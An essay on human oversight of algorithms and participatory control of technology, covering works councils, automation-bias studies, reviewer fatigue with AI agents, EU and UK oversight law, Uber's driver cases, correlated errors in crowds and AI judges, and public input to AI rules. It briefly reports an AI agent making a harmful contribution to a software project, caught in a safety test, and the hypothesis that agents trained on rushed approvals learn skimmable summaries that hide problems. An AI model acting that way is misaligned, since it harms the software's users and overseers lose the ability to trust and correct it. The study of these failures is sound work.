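Romer and Rosenthal's model helps explain why requiring a works council's agreement may give workers more influence than a third of the seats on a board. Suppose a delivery company wants to keep each rider's location data for 100 days, and the works council thinks ten days are enough to settle complaints. Until they agree, the company may not collect the data at all. That is ten days short of what the council wants, so it will accept up to ten days more than it wants, or 20 in total. If both sides expect the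 conciliation committee to allow 30 days, the council will accept up to 30. Either result is much closer to the council's preference than to the company's. If worker directors voted against the same plan, they could lose by eight votes to four, and the company could introduce it the next day.

German law also addresses the other weakness of formal power, the reviewer's lack of information. Since 2021, the law has treated help from an outside expert as necessary when a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, and the employer generally has to pay for it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this means the reviewer is informed more often, without relying on the company's own account of its software. Yugoslavia's councils, by contrast, usually heard from experts who worked for the managers.

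The right doesn't cover every AI tool that employees use at work. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court heard a case about a manufacturer that let its staff use ChatGPT for work through a web browser, with their own private accounts. The works council wanted the company to block ChatGPT until the two sides had reached an agreement, but the court refused. ChatGPT's provider might record what the employees typed, but their employer couldn't see it, so the employer had not introduced a device it could use to monitor them. The decision would probably have been different for a company account that let managers read the conversations.

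A veto's influence also depends on what it covers. A council can use it to bargain over which data a dispatch program records, who may see them and whether managers may use them to discipline a rider. An employer in a hurry may offer concessions on other matters to get an agreement. But section 87 doesn't let the council veto the 40-minute delivery target itself, just as the cord at NUMMI didn't let workers reduce the number of cars. The right also doesn't help employees at the many German workplaces that have never elected a council.

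A works council also cannot forbid a company to replace the workers it represents with software. When an employer plans to close a department, the council can negotiate how the closure happens and force the employer to compensate people who lose their jobs, but the employer still decides whether to close it. TikTok's content moderators in Berlin faced this limit in 2025, when the company planned to close their department of about 150 people and rely on AI and outside contractors instead. In July they went on strike for better severance terms, while TikTok was already arranging to have the work done without them.

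## Whether human reviewers catch and stop AI errors

A works council bargains over a system before managers can switch it on, but most rules on automated decisions rely on a less demanding safeguard, a person who checks the system's proposals one case at a time. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that require such checks in courts, police forces and other public bodies. He concluded that people can't do the checking required of them, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look safe enough to use.

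### What 41 policies expected

| What the document does | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself | 20 | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding somebody who approves everything |
| Stresses that officials keep their discretion | 14 | Officials often follow bad advice and overrule good advice |
| Demands "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and explaining the machine's answers can make people trust wrong ones more |

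His first conclusion draws on research into automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Somebody with this bias may act on a false alarm or overlook a fire because no alarm went off. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they really were.

American judges made a different mistake by frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. So obedience is only part of the problem. People also struggle to tell which of a machine's suggestions are wrong, and letting them overrule it doesn't reliably improve the results.

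To support his second conclusion, Green discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change a sentence, and that raises the worries about error and bias that had troubled the court. The judge's discretion reassured the court, but it neither made the score useful nor resolved those worries.

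The reviewer may also take the blame for the system's errors, becoming what Elish called a moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Before an agency could adopt an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing and show through experiments that the officials who use the algorithm can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council has discussed and approved it.

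A council that votes once can spend months on a question that a reviewer might face hundreds of times a week. It may still approve a bad system, and it gets much of its information from the agency that wants the system. But unlike someone who reviews single cases, it can reject even an accurate system entirely because people oppose its purpose.

Much of this evidence is old, since it came from risk scores, early facial recognition and experiments before 2022. Green also thought that better design might improve oversight, and he saw promise in making people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Researchers have since tried this with doctors using a faulty AI.

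### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and call each one normal or abnormal. An AI system also gave its answer, and the researchers told the physicians that it had been 96% accurate in tests. They then made the system fail in steps, so that it was correct on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

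Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half listened first, gave their own answer, and could change it after seeing the AI's. This technique is called cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case before a suggestion can influence them.

The accuracy of the physicians' final answers fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

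The AI was always wrong in the last block, and there were only two possible answers, so physicians were right only when they contradicted it. They overruled it 58% of the time and accepted its wrong answer 42% of the time. In the group that listened first, the initial answers didn't become less accurate as the AI got worse, and from the second block onwards, physicians working without the AI did better than those working with it. Some physicians must have heard the recording correctly and then given up the right answer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed reviewer decides for herself, but these reviewers sometimes deferred to the AI even when they knew enough to decide.

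Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's didn't help. In the last block, physicians who did so got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Having heard that the AI was 96% accurate, the physicians may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong.

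Review also lowered accuracy in the first block. A hospital that accepted all the AI's answers would have got 90% of them right, about 8.6 points more than the physicians did. In the last block it would have got none right, so review added 58.3 points. Suppose a hospital's AI performs as it did in the first block on most cases, but as it did in the last block on a share *p* of them, and that every mistake is equally harmful. Review then improves the overall result only if 58.3*p* > 8.6(1 − *p*), which means that *p* must be above about 13%.

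Few hospitals would keep an AI that broke down completely in more than one case out of eight. On these figures, a hospital with a good AI would do better to detect breakdowns in some other way. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers monitor the AI's results across thousands of patients, where a sudden drop in the share of abnormal findings is easier to see than in a single case. The calculation would change if the mistakes physicians prevented were more serious than the ones they introduced.

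The trial has several limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI always got worse in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so the trial can't separate the effect of the wrong advice from the effect of the mismatch. The physicians had no patient to examine and no other test results. On a real ward they would have both, but they would also have less time, and the AI might fail more subtly. The sessions took place in 2023 and 2024, but the improvement in models since then matters little because the researchers controlled how often the AI was wrong.

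### Bad advice, good advice and a second source of information

Other experiments have found that wrong advice can do even more damage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the suggestions were always right for the first ten images, but they were wrong for 12 of the other 40.

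| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Doctors also don't necessarily learn from their mistakes. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI system labeled fictitious patients as either highly sensitive to a treatment or not, but the treatment worked equally well for both groups. Physicians treated the patients one at a time and saw each outcome, so they had the evidence to discover that the labels were wrong, but they struggled to do so.

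These experiments deliberately gave people bad advice, so we can't infer from them how often reviewers fail at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that ten described over-reliance or related biases. Others described clinicians dismissing alerts or losing trust in the system after a few errors even though it was performing as expected.

AI advice can also help a great deal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made correct decisions far more likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were unaided. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a second opinion from AI on possible collapsed lungs improved emergency specialists' performance on subtle cases by 42.6 points. Here the AI was catching what the doctors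 had missed. It is harder to arrange for doctors to catch what the AI misses, because a wrong "all clear" doesn't give them a particular place to look again, as a correct alert does.

Reviewers have also caught a machine's errors outside the laboratory. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. An evaluation that Green cites found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. They could judge a case without relying on the tool's data because they knew what the caller had alleged, which the score left out. The physicians with headphones, by contrast, had only the recording that the AI had supposedly analysed too. In a UK AI Security Institute test of July 2026, a human reviewer who was not part of the test rejected an AI agent's harmful contribution to a software project.

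It therefore seems to matter a good deal whether the reviewer has information that the machine lacks. Requiring a review can't guarantee this. A hospital could provide that information by letting the physician examine the patient, and a delivery company could do so by sending a supervisor to look at the flooded road.

### How oversight can wear down the overseer

The people in these experiments reviewed a few dozen cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more worried about people who supervise AI agents every day. An agent carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as writing and testing a program, and stops from time to time to ask for approval. Their claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", and it works roughly as follows:

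1. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anybody can read them, and keeps asking for approval.
2. The person gets tired of approving and starts to rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests.
3. Because the agent does most of the work, the person practises it less and loses track of the details. When something goes badly wrong, the person is poorly prepared to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.
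4. The developer may use people's approvals to train the next version of the agent. If a tired reviewer's quick yes counts as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next reviewer will find it harder to notice a problem.

The first three steps are plausible, and research on older kinds of automation supports them. There is also some direct evidence of lost skill in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

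The fourth step is still a hypothesis, but something close to it has happened. The opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded model answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. A company that trained on those grades would be correcting its AI with another AI's output while believing that people had done the grading.

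Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could limit approvals to decisions that need human judgement, group related actions so reviewers see them together, and let software do the routine checks. They could also make reviewers write down their own view first, but the heart-sound trial gives reason to doubt that this catches more errors. Schlicker and colleagues point out that it might still be worth doing to keep people in practice. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, remove targets that reward fast approval, and make sure reviewers don't profit from what they approve.

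People need to practise without AI to maintain their skills. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that a system which distributes work between people and AI agents should sometimes give people tasks purely for practice, even if the AI could do them slightly more efficiently. The AI would at first give junior staff templates and partial solutions, then less help as they improved. This would make everyday work slightly less efficient in return for better judgement in a rare emergency, so employers under pressure will probably be tempted to skip it.

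The most useful remedy may be to plant known errors among the real cases. Suppose a supervisor approves about 400 changes a week to a delivery company's routes, and the company secretly adds 20 changes that are clearly wrong. If she stops five of them, she is probably missing about three quarters of the real errors of that kind. The company could not have learned this from her approval record alone. But reviewers may learn to recognize the planted errors, the company can plant only errors it has thought of, and it may use the scores to punish reviewers instead of giving them a rest.

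Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine gives you a page to evaluate in your own time, whereas an agent asks you to authorize an action that is already under way. They also doubt that training AI to follow human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less careful. These arguments seem reasonable, but they report no new experiment, and only long trials with the same reviewers could show how much skill people lose or whether the remedies preserve it.

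### Checking everything takes away the time saved

Even an alert and skilled reviewer needs time. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of AI in policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that careful review can cancel the benefit that led a police force to adopt AI. They distinguish narrow AI, which does one defined task such as producing a risk score, from general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. An officer can compare a risk score with what she knows about the case. But if a general-purpose model summarizes the case file, it has done her analysis for her, and she can't tell whether it left out an important witness unless she reads the file herself.

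Suppose an officer takes 60 minutes to read a file and write a summary. With AI, she can read a finished summary in five minutes, and checking it against the file takes her another 45.

| How the officer checks | Average time per file | Time saved | What she can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the summary | 5 minutes | 55 minutes | Obvious nonsense |
| Reads every file as well | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | Errors and omissions |
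| Reads one file in ten as well | 9.5 minutes | 50.5 minutes | Errors and omissions in a tenth of the cases |

A police force that has already promised the government savings of 55 minutes per file has in effect decided that nobody will read the files. The compromise in the last row would show the force roughly how often the software makes mistakes, but it does nothing for the other nine suspects or victims, whose files nobody has opened.

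Relins and Birks call it incoherent to expect both the full saving and real oversight. This is too strong as a general claim, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. An officer can search a file for a quotation in seconds, and a computer can check a mathematical proof that took years to find. Their argument applies better to summaries and assessments, where the worst error may be an omission. They also cite Rein (2025), which found that AI-written code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

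They think oversight of narrow AI is workable, which may be too optimistic. Narrow AI produced both the facial matches that misled police in London and the risk scores that judges overrode, with worse results. General-purpose AI may also produce text that is harder to check, even for an officer who is good at checking it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes that people put less effort into thinking of an alternative when a recommendation is fluent and coherent.

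Police forces commonly try to solve the problem by reserving careful review for high-stakes uses. Relins and Birks argue that a routine incident summary becomes a high-stakes document if a supervisor later uses it to decide whether a child is in danger. They want forces to prefer narrow tools where these exist and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until someone has tested it on specific police tasks. Like Green, they would require an agency to produce evidence before it starts, instead of relying on a reviewer to fix problems later.

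### What the law requires of a reviewer

Lawmakers have mostly kept the reviewer and described the job in more detail.

| Rule | What it requires of the reviewer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Take a real part in decisions that seriously affect somebody, if the organization wants to avoid the limits on solely automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
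| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Have the competence, training and authority for the job, understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and be able to disregard, override or stop the system | Applies to the first high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Decide personally whether to suspend or close a worker's account, and have the training and authority to override the software | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law |
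| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Be involved in a "meaningful" way, or else extra safeguards apply | Passed in 2025 |
| UK Joint Committee on Human Rights | Be informed and independent enough to reach a view of their own | Recommendation of September 2026 |

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns the company that builds a high-risk system, which must design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign suitable people to oversee it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

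Article 14 requires that the reviewer can remain aware of automation bias, but resisting it is harder. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Participants in the heart-sound trial, most of whom had medical training, were free to disregard the AI, yet they made errors by following it in 42% of the last cases. An organization can therefore give its reviewers everything on the list and still find that they miss many of the errors.

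*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that even when a system complies with these articles, a court could still find under data protection law that the machine made the decision. The paper adds that an outsider can almost never prove that a human made it, because a signature looks the same whether the signer thought for an hour or a second.

The Platform Work Directive, which applies to companies such as food delivery and taxi apps, bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalizing reviewers for doing their job. McClune complains that workplaces tend to penalize the person who overrides the system, and a reviewer who expects trouble for every override will approve more than she should. The directive also gives workers a right to an explanation and a review of decisions about them, and the platform must reply to a request for review within two weeks. But it can't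 easily protect a reviewer from a manager who quietly gives the next promotion to a faster colleague.

The UK Act leaves "meaningful" vague. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a system that has a person decide its uncertain cases without AI advice and approve the rest. If 20 cases in 100 are uncertain, the person decides those 20 and may simply sign the other 80. It is unclear whether signing those 80 would count as meaningful involvement. This arrangement would also miss cases where the system is confident but wrong.

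The parliamentary committee set a higher standard, stating that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", as quoted in Digital Society & Policy's *Human rights in the loop* (2026). It said a reviewer needs to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. The physicians who had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion formed such a view, but some abandoned it afterward. Tom Crick, the scientific adviser who wrote the article in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and enough time to act on their view. The committee also recommended prior approval for high-risk AI systems and an independent body to oversee them. These recommendations are closer to Green's proposal than to a rule about reviewers. The government has no duty to adopt any of the committee's recommendations.

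### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

A court has had to decide whether Uber's human reviewers played a real part in closing several drivers' accounts. Uber suspected the drivers of fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision. Uber answered that employees on its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, Uber had not shown that the employees' work was much more than symbolic. It couldn't point to a case in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. According to the AI Incident Database, the drivers had no opportunity to be heard. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)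 reports that Uber failed to comply with the judgment, and that in October a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The court's reasoning comes close to testing whether human reviewers constrain the software. The judges looked for cases in which something a driver said might have changed the result, and didn't consider it enough that a person had looked at the file. This is a better test than counting how often reviewers overrule the software, which some European guidance treats as a sign of meaningful review. A company could meet an override quota by reversing a few decisions at random, and a perfect reviewer might miss the quota if the software made few errors.

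In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, says that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and had blocked others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The authority found no human intervention at all in these decisions, whereas in the Kraków case Uber could name employees.

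The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal. A consultancy's blog post, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), adds that Uber says people are involved in these decisions today and drivers can challenge them. Uber could support this with cases where a driver explained what had happened and a reviewer reopened the account. It lacked such cases in 2023.

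## Whether more participants mean more control

Adding reviewers can help when one reviewer misses too many of a machine's errors. A large group can outperform almost any of its members, but only if the members make different mistakes. Even then, whoever consulted the group may be free to ignore its answer.

### How a thousand opinions can be worth five

Suppose 1,000 riders each estimate how many of tomorrow's orders will arrive late, and a typical estimate is off by 100. If their errors are independent, the estimates that are too high mostly cancel those that are too low, and the average is typically off by only about 3 (100/√1,000). If the riders have all seen the same wrong weather forecast, they tend to err in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

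Let σ² be the variance of each person's error and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). If *m* people erred independently, the variance of their average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

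With 1,000 people and a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between their errors, the effective number of independent people is 1,000/200.8, or about 5. The riders' average is then typically off by about 45 orders, instead of about 3 if their errors were independent.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
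| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows, in an analysis of panels of AI judges, that when judgments have a correlation of ρ, a panel of any size provides no more evidence than 1/ρ independent judges. At a correlation of 0.2, a million people provide no more evidence than five independent people.

A correlation of 0.2 is realistic, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Three AI models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, so consulting all three was worth about 1.2 independent opinions. Newer models forecast better, but their errors aren't necessarily more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the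 items, which would almost never happen with independent judges.

Unanimous approval can be much less reassuring than it looks. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. This rises to about once in 2,000 if the hidden variables that determine their answers have a correlation of 0.2.

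*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the formula describes averages and doesn't cap every gain from a majority vote. Suppose 1,000 people are each right 60% of the time. On one question in five they all copy the same source, and on the rest they think for themselves, which gives a correlation of 0.2. The majority is right almost every time when they think for themselves and 60% of the time when they copy, or 92% overall (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6). A majority of five independent people would be right only 68% of the time. But almost all the crowd's mistakes come from questions where the source they copied was wrong, and adding more voters would not correct them.

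### When everybody reads the same AI summary

An AI summary could be such a source. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or none. People's attitudes moved about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the summary they had seen.

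That effect is small for one person. But suppose a summary shifted every reader's estimate by that amount in the same direction, upward on some questions and downward on others. The shared error would add 0.25² = 0.0625 to an individual variance of 1, so ρ, the correlation between readers' errors, would be 0.0625/1.0625, or about 0.06. If their errors were otherwise independent, the average of a thousand readers' estimates would then be about as accurate as the average from 17 fully independent readers.

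Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI help makes people's ideas more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reviews studies in which people who used ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas, and in which AI suggestions improved individual stories but made them more like one another. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people who searched for answers alongside AI agents made more unique guesses than people who searched without them.

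A hospital experiment in China suggests why the results differ. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had 336 medical trainees classify 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. Some had AI help during a training workshop, some while they diagnosed, some both times and some never. The researchers then calculated how well committees of three trainees would have done by majority vote, and how much better if the trainees' errors had been independent.

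| AI help | Average trainee correct | Committee of three correct | Points lost to shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 5.1 |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 6.4 |
| While diagnosing only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 2.0 |

AI help while diagnosing made the trainees' errors less alike. Beginners without help probably misread the same difficult scans, and the AI corrected many of those shared mistakes. The AI was wrong on five of the 30 scans, but trainees who had help only while diagnosing rejected its wrong answers about two thirds of the time. So AI advice can replace one shared error with another, and whether a group gains depends on which error is larger and how readily people reject bad advice.

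There is little evidence yet about large crowds outside the laboratory. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. After accounting for forecasters moving towards the truth, he found no significant pull towards the AI models' answers. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models he tested.

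People can also consult several AI systems. In the experiments reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), small panels of AI advisers improved people's accuracy, but larger panels did not improve it further. People relied too much on panels that largely agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Rosenberg's swarm also exposes people to different views, but its software chooses which views reach each group.

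All this concerns accuracy, but a vote is often about what people want. If 600 of 1,000 riders want a 50-minute limit because they all dislike dangerous riding, their agreement isn't an error, and in a binding vote they count as 600. However, a summary they all read can change what they want. If 45% of riders would accept a shorter limit and opinions follow a bell curve, a summary that shifts opinion toward the shorter limit by a quarter of a standard deviation raises that to 55%. The riders would still pass the test of constraint, because a different vote would have produced a different limit, but whoever wrote the summary would have decided which way the vote went.

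### ORAKEL

In 1971, West German television tried mass participation by computer with its ORAKEL programmes, which let viewers join live debates from home. Eva Schauerte tells their history in a chapter of *Frictions* (Gómez-Venegas, 2023). Helmut Krauch, a systems researcher who advised the government, wanted citizens, scientists and politicians to correct one another through constant feedback, an idea he called computer democracy.

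Krauch drew on the Delphi method, which researchers developed at the American think tank RAND. In its first experiment, in 1951, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs would cripple the US arms industry. They never met, but between rounds the researchers gave them summaries of the results and further information. The estimates first ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and ended up between 167 and 360. RAND's researchers counted this as a success, although nobody could easily check the answer. Feedback of this kind makes answers more alike whether or not it makes them more accurate.

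An ORAKEL broadcast worked roughly as follows:

1. Experts debated a subject such as environmental protection in the studio. A panel of citizens, chosen as a cross-section of society, could interrupt them.
2. The programme put questions to viewers, who telephoned their answers.
3. Students wrote down the answers and transferred them to punched cards for a computer.
4. Two analysts explained the results on air, and the debate continued.

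ORAKEL's first season brought in almost 3,000 calls, and some viewers who couldn't get through tried to force their way into the studio. About two thirds of participants wanted politicians to take its results into account. Politicians from both main parties doubted that ORAKEL added anything to parliamentary democracy. Krauch himself worried that few poorer people took part, a problem that more callers would not necessarily have corrected.

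The callers could change the studio debate but had no power over the policies it was about. Krauch had little control over the programme either. Although he protested strongly, the broadcasters dropped most of the scientists' data from the second season. His research group then lost the government's support and broke up.

### Facebook's three votes

Facebook gave its users a formal but conditional vote on its rules. It had changed its terms of service in February 2009, and a consumer website warned that the company could keep people's photos after they left. According to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), by the American privacy organization EPIC, 150,000 users joined a protest group. EPIC also threatened to complain to the federal regulator, and Facebook restored the old terms.

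Facebook (2009) promised that users could vote on future policies, and that the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users voted. Users could not vote on when and how the company released products. Later policy changes would go to a vote only if enough people commented on them. EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) gives the threshold as 7,000 comments.

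| Vote | Votes cast | Result | Votes needed to bind Facebook | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 74% for its proposal | 60 million | Adopted it |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 87% against | Over 270 million | Adopted it |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 88% against | Over 300 million | Adopted it |

Turnout never reached 1% in any of the three Facebook votes, so all of them were only advisory. Facebook followed the majority in 2009, when the majority agreed with it, and overruled the majority in both 2012 votes. The vote totals come from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009), Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* and a statement by Facebook's vice president Elliot Schrage, *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012).

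Because the rule set the threshold as a percentage of users, it became harder to meet as Facebook grew. The number of votes needed rose from 60 million to more than 300 million in under four years. Facebook's lawyer said in 2009 that the company would consider lowering the threshold, but Schrage confirmed in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (June 2012) that the process hadn't changed.

The December proposal included ending the votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), Schrage argued that the comment trigger had rewarded "the quantity of comments over their quality", and that regulators around the world now held the company to account. Both points have some merit. The activist group Europe v. Facebook had produced 30,000 comments on the German version of the earlier proposal, and a regulator can fine a company, which users can't. But 589,141 people voted to keep the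 existing documents, and they still lost their right to vote.

These voters were less than 0.1% of Facebook's users and didn't represent the rest. But the 150,000 protesters of 2009 were also less than 0.1% of its users, and Facebook gave way to them within weeks. The protesters had attracted bad publicity and the threat of a legal complaint, while the voters of 2012 had only a procedure whose conditions Facebook had written. Users also seem to have achieved more by commenting than by voting. After the comment period in November 2012 and talks with regulators, Facebook clarified how it would share information with its affiliates.

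The promise of a vote was itself useful to Facebook. IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quotes researchers who called the first vote "democracy theatre", meant to ward off criticism. Two founders of the protest group had also joined Facebook employees in running an official group on users' rights. Selznick might have called this cooptation, though in return the protesters got new terms stating that Facebook's permission to use people's content ended when they deleted it.

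### One token, one vote

Some online organizations make their votes binding by writing the rules into software. In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, members hold digital tokens and usually get one vote per token, and the software can carry out their decision without a manager's approval. Control can still lie in the rules that everybody has to follow, as Galloway argued about the internet, even if there is no headquarters to overrule the members.

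Token voting favours whoever owns the most tokens. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported in 2022 that across ten major DAOs, less than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Suppose 1,000 people hold tokens, ten of them have 9% each, and the other 990 share the remaining 10%. Any six of the ten hold 54% of the votes, enough to pass any proposal by majority. The effective number of equal voters is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is about 12. If another 10,000 people joined and bought their tokens from the 990, the ten would keep all their power.

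Even a binding vote can come too late to stop some of the actions it covers. In 2023 the foundation behind Arbitrum, a network for processing cryptocurrency transactions, asked token holders to approve its control of 750 million tokens. It had already begun to spend some of them, and it described the vote as ratifying decisions it had made. Most of the votes cast were against. After an outcry, the foundation split the proposal into parts and accepted restrictions on the tokens, so the holders did constrain it, but only after it had spent some of them.

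### Asking the public how an AI should behave

AI companies have also asked the public for help with their rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults which principles a chatbot should follow. They used Polis, the tool Weyl recommends. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, so they helped choose what the group voted on. However, the researchers wrote the first statements and removed unsuitable ones.

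The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles used in training. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. They then trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list was about as capable as the other and showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories. Statements that divided the participants mostly dropped out, so the process did least to settle their biggest disagreements.

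This was an experiment, and Anthropic had no obligation to use the result. It took one principle from the public's list, on respecting the needs of people with disabilities, for the Claude 3 models it released in 2024. In 2026 it replaced its own list with a much longer document that its staff wrote with advice from outside experts.

OpenAI had started with a pilot in June 2023. Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, describes how it worked with the same non-profit to have members of the US public rank the risks of AI. Its larger exercise concerned the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. The process had four stages:

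1. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices.
2. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time.
3. Where they disagreed, a researcher or another AI model proposed changes to the document.
4. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt.

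OpenAI therefore set the agenda and made the final decision. It didn't ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant. It acknowledged these limits, including that its choice of prompts had shaped the answers.

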